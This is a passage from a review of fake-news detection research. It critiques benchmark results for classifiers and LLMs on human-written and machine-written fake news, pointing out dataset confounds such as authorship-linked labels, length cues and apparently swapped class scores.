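The large RoBERTa model wrongly flagged three-quarters of the paraphrased real articles as fake. This happened because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the model could identify those articles by their machine style alone. It would also have flagged real articles that a newsroom had edited with ChatGPT. The near-perfect scores on ChatGPT's fakes are therefore poor evidence that the encoders could detect falsehood.

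Retraining largely removed the bias and raised the share of human-written fake news that RoBERTa caught from 78% to 84%. However, the before-and-after comparison leaves out human-written real news, so the retrained model may also have labelled more of it as fake.

Later datasets have the same problem. In *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models*, Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe (2025) trained or prompted six classifiers to sort articles into real articles, fake articles written by humans and fake articles written by LLMs. Their test set had 1,058 articles from ISOT, an earlier collection called VLPFN, and articles they generated with Llama and Mistral.

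| Classifier | Accuracy | Human-made and LLM-made fakes confused |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 95% | 5% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94% | 6% |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 91% | 9% |
| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 82% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 75% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B, three examples | 57% | 54% |

The data contains no truthful machine-written articles, so a classifier can recognise the third class, machine-written fake news, by authorship alone. Length also helps, because the LLM-made training articles averaged 264 words, compared with 382 for human-made fakes and 528 for real news. RoBERTa was perfect on the ISOT articles and on those the team generated, but scored 91% on VLPFN.

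Mistral's low score comes more from misjudging authorship than from misjudging truth. It correctly labelled only 36 of the 327 LLM-made fakes, but it labelled another 254 as human-made fakes, so it recognised 290 of them, or 89%, as fake.

### MegaFake and its failure to transfer

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) built *MegaFake*, a much larger collection that does include truthful machine-written news. They used two language models, GLM and Llama, to turn stories from GossipCop and PolitiFact into 129,085 articles labelled fake and 41,706 labelled legitimate. The fake articles are restyled stories, true stories with altered details, blends of a true and a false story, and newly written stories. The legitimate ones are polished or summarised versions of real news.

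Fine-tuned models did well on MegaFake, but failed when trained on its GossipCop part and tested on the original GossipCop stories, or the reverse. The table shows their accuracy.

| Fine-tuned model | MegaFake, articles by Llama | Trained on MegaFake, tested on GossipCop | Trained on GossipCop, tested on MegaFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.5% | 51.1% | 48.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.8% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
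| DeBERTa | 94.9% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The encoders do no better than chance in the last two columns. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines deceive in different ways, but MegaFake's labels may explain it just as well. Its restyled class includes true stories that were rewritten in a sensational tone, with their content unchanged, and labelled fake. Judging by the article counts, these make up about three-quarters of the restyled GossipCop items. A detector trained on them learns to associate a sensational tone with fake news, even though many true celebrity stories on GossipCop are sensational.

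The published per-class scores also seem to have the two labels swapped. They fit test sets in which 74% of GLM's articles and 77% of Llama's are legitimate, but in the dataset those are exactly the shares of fakes. Correcting the labels would not change the fine-tuned models' accuracies, but it would reverse the paper's finding that these models recognise legitimate news better than fake news.

### A CNN on words and a CNN on probabilities

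*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares Kim's CNN with newer detectors on three collections that contain LLM-written news: VLPFN and the extended PolitiFact and GossipCop sets released by Su and colleagues. The table gives accuracy.

| Detector | PolitiFact++ | GossipCop++ | VLPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's CNN | 65.5% | 79.0% | 62.3% |
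| BERT | 82.4% | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa | 84.1% | 89.7% | 76.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 84.8% | 89.2% | 80.1% |
| SheepDog | 88.3% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| LIFE | 90.0% | 93.7% | 89.0% |

The CNN is far behind BERT on the two small collections, which have about 180 and 620 training articles. On GossipCop++, which has about 6,600, the gap shrinks to 8.5 points. Too little training data, rather than anything peculiar to machine-written text, therefore probably explains much of the CNN's weakness. The PolitiFact++ test set has only about 46 articles, so LIFE's lead over SheepDog there amounts to one article.

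LIFE, the team's own detector, looks at how predictable an article is to a language model. It instructs Llama 2 to rewrite the news as fake and records the probability that the model would give to each token of the original. The average for an article of N tokens is

s = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give s = 1.54. Fake articles tended to have lower values than real ones, meaning that the model found their wording more likely. LIFE keeps the ten sentences that most affect a BERT classifier's verdict and passes their token probabilities to a CNN followed by a transformer. Removing the CNN hurt accuracy most, so convolution works better here on probabilities than on words.

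High token probability is also typical of machine-written text. The team describes both classes in GossipCop++ as LLM-generated, but the set has 4,169 "real" articles, the same number as the human-written real articles in Su and colleagues' version. If they are the same articles, LIFE's score of 93.7% on that set may partly come from telling machine-written text from human-written text. The newest models used to generate the test articles were GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, so the results don't show how well LIFE would work on text from current models.

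### Stories that mix truth and falsehood

A writer can make a true report false by changing one figure or reversing one statement. Most of the words stay the same, so a word-count classifier receives almost the same counts, and an encoder receives a text with the tone and structure of real news.

Schuster and colleagues reversed the meaning of statements in New York Times articles. Grover's detector, trained on such examples, was 53% accurate when an article had two changes and 65% accurate when it had six or ten. People also missed many of the machine-made falsehoods, though access to outside sources helped them.

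Current language models do better but have the same weakness. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (April 2026) used language models to turn 4,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site Snopes into 6,798 fake stories of six kinds. The table shows the share of these stories that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged, with little or no reasoning before the answer and with a medium amount. Each figure is an average over two ways of revising the stories.

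| Kind of story | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built around a false claim | 88% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Invented from a topic | 72% | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| Modelled on a real article | 60% | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| True facts in an invented context | 55% | 51% | 62% | 74% |
| True claim with the wrong context | 48% | 45% | 57% | 65% |
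| Small changes to true facts | 45% | 49% | 52% | 63% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini both caught most stories built around a false claim, though Snopes's verdicts are online and the models may have memorised some of them. Even the best set-up missed more than a third of the stories that made small changes to true facts. The paper says that reasoning improved both models, but the figures support this only for Gemini, which gained between 3 and 12 points on every kind of story. GPT-5.1 gained on some kinds and lost on others.

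Stories with invented quotations or authorities were easier to detect, perhaps because they contained something the model could check. When Gemini was right, its reasoning mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names.

Both models did best on stories about AI and technology and significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also weak on local news, and Gemini on politics. The paper suggests that the models' pretraining data contained more text about technology, while local and health stories need regional or specialist knowledge. This explanation is plausible for local news but less so for COVID-19, which was one of the most heavily covered subjects of the decade.

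All the stories in the benchmark are fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. The models also need testing on real news. In Lai's test on real GossipCop stories, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly labelled far fewer stories as fake than GPT-5.2, a close relative of GPT-5.1. Gemini's lead in the table is therefore unlikely to come from a tendency to label everything fake, although the two tests used different stories and prompts.
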